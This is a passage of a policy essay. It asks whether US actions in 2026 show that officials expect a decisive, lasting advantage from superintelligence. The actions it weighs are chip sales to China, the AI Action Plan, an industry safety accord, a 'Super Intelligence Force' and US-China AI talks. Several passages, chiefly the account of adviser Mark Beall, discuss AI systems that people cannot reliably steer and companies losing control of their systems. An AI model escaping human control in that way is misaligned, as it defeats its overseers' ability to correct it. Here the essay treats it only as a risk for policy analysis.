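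The sales matter because a country's supply of chips limits how many automated researchers it can run. Suppose the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If China then buys chips equal to a tenth of the American total, it doubles its own supply and the American lead falls from tenfold to fivefold. Anyone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would see such a sale as giving up half of the American advantage.

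The administration had favoured stricter controls. On its official *AI Action Plan* page, it promised stronger enforcement of the limits on exporting computing power and said it would stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. So either its view of the H200 changed or different parts of the government disagreed.

People close to the president made a commercial argument for exports. American Global Strategies, a consultancy that Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded, called the AI race "a marathon, not a sprint" in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. It argued that controls on general-purpose AI technology might already have outlived their usefulness because they encouraged China to develop substitutes. It expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to have a large share of the Chinese market.

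Selling American chips to China makes sense if the race lasts for decades and the prize is market share, because American companies earn money they can spend on research and Chinese developers continue to rely on American chips and software. It makes much less sense if the race will end in a few years, since the buyer needs the chips only until then. The consultancy wrote that falling behind in AI would leave countries open to coercion, but it did not suggest that one breakthrough would decide the race.

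The permission to sell chips to China may have changed little in practice. Nvidia's August 2026 revenue forecast assumed no data-centre sales to China, as HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). But the decision to allow the sales is better evidence of what officials believed than the number of chips China bought. It is the clearest sign that the people who made it did not expect a short race with a permanent winner.

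### Pre-emption and talks

The government has published little about stopping a rival's project. The Action Plan asked the intelligence agencies to collect and distribute information on foreign frontier projects, and in June Trump made this a priority for the director of national intelligence. In May 2026, Mahmood went further and recommended a "toolkit" to track such projects and possibly disable them, which he probably would not have done if the government had already announced one. But a government would keep plans for sabotage in a classified annex, so the lack of published plans is very weak evidence that none exist.

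After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its own statement, the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

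The American choice of name suggests that officials now took superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't show what they thought superintelligence would do. A government would want such talks if it feared losing control of its own systems or expected China to panic as the United States pulled ahead. A government that wanted a trade agreement might also add AI to the agenda because it was in the news. The administration had already made part of the case for such talks in August, when it wrote in its science and technology strategy that mutual restraint can sometimes deny rivals an advantage and save money. Its examples were the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space, and did not include AI.

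### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

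These rules resemble a bank's controls against fraud. They could help a company notice that it was losing control of a system, but they give the government no power to direct the research, move it to a secure site or keep the results secret. So if Trump believed that one of the six companies was about to build something that could disarm China, he was still leaving it under private control.

That may be because he did not believe it, although earlier that month he had declared that whoever won AI would win. He may also have wanted to avoid anything that seemed to slow the industry. He had promised never to "stifle" AI, and a mandatory system would have required an act of Congress.

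Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw superintelligence as a national security matter as well as a business one. An intelligence chief is well placed to watch foreign projects and protect American ones, but he would also be a sensible choice if the main worry was AI that could hack American networks. The force's name alone does not show whether it was meant to win a race, supervise companies or respond to accidents.

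Officials who disagreed could have produced this mixture of actions without any of them holding a consistent theory. The Commerce Department considers exports, the Pentagon wants better software, the intelligence agencies worry about theft and the president wants deals. An official who believed in decisive strategic advantage might have got a phrase into a memorandum while a sceptic in another office approved the sale of chips.

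### What advisers tell officials

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI strategy, has put the premise to policymakers more bluntly than most. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he told an audience in Washington that AGI "could mean decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage". He said that as nations realised this, they might be more tempted to start a preventive war. He thought there might be only about 1,000 days left to prepare.

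Beall listed weapons that AGI might make possible, including new biological weapons, fast-changing cyberweapons and drone swarms that could kill a country's leaders overnight. He did not explain how any of these would counter missile submarines, so his examples illustrate his claim of permanent advantage but do not establish it. His warning about war needs less support, because it depends on what governments come to believe.

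He wanted the United States to win its familiar competition with China for economic and military strength, but he did not conclude that it should race to AGI. He saw the AGI race as a separate contest, between humanity and its own creations rather than between nations. He said it could not be won, "only survived", because no one knew how to build advanced systems that people could reliably steer. He therefore called for a treaty with China. In effect, he accepted that AGI could bring decisive power but denied that the country that built it would control it.

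Some of his other advice would make a treaty harder to get. He wanted much stricter limits on the technology China could obtain, a faster start to the Golden Dome missile shield, and plans to deter raids on data centres and the murder of researchers. Each is a reasonable precaution against an attack, but if Chinese leaders already feared American superintelligence, the missile shield would give them another reason to fear it.

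*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an essay in The Cipher Brief, rejects the premise. It argues that AI is a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". It estimates the American lead in models at two or three months and argues that China is ahead in spreading AI through its economy. China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, for example. American forces can take more than a year to certify a new model, several times longer than a three-month lead would last.

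The point about certification is strong because it concerns turning capability into usable power, where the case for a decisive advantage is weak. The point about thresholds is weaker, because steady progress can still have sudden effects, as Yudkowsky's examples showed. The writer also did not consider whether AI might soon do its own research and so widen a small lead.

The essay also claims that US strategy assumes a decisive race to AGI, and it cites the Action Plan as proof, but the main documents do not contain that belief. Like the essay, the plan criticizes slow adoption, and it calls for selling American systems to the world. The two are closer on this point than the essay suggests. The essay's description better fits the leading AI companies, which are spending the money and several of which say that superintelligence is their goal.

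### Planning for eight worlds

Other advisers think that officials should avoid betting on either view. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, advised them to prepare for AI-driven crises that might arrive this decade, whether or not they expected AGI. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026), a reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay, offers a way to do this that starts from three questions: whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a while, whether rivals will find it hard or easy to copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. The two possible answers to each question combine to give eight possible worlds.

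In the four worlds without superintelligence, a narrow lead is not decisive, and the essay favours spreading AI over unlimited spending on frontier AI. The table gives the essay's main advice for the four worlds with superintelligence.

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| China is racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls and protect models from theft | Race defensively and make the country resilient to AI-enabled attacks |
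| China is not racing | Keep the frontier secure and slow down where safety requires it | Weigh holding back against using a brief lead to build defences |

A Manhattan Project thus makes sense in only one of the eight worlds. If we assume, for illustration, that the two answers to each of the three questions are equally likely and that the questions are independent, the chance of being in that world is 12.5 per cent, and the chance that superintelligence is both possible and hard to copy is 25 per cent. The answers are probably not independent, because China would be more likely to race if it saw superintelligence coming, so 12.5 per cent may be too low.

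Even in that world, the framework covers only speed and lead. The essay argues that the winner could gain enduring economic and military advantages, but it does not address whether these would defeat a nuclear deterrent. To estimate the chance of a decisive strategic advantage, one would have to multiply the 25 per cent by the chance that conversion, disarmament, non-interference and control all hold as well.

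US actions mostly match the framework's advice for worlds in which AI progress levels off or AI is easy to copy. The government promoted American systems abroad, encouraged open-weight models, urged agencies to adopt AI faster and left security largely to the companies. Officials may not have reasoned this way, though, and some of their words, such as "enduring", fit a world where catching up is hard.

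Policy can also affect whether a lead lasts. As the essay points out, looser export controls make it easier for rivals to catch up. If the administration sold chips because it thought no lead would last, the sales would make that more likely.
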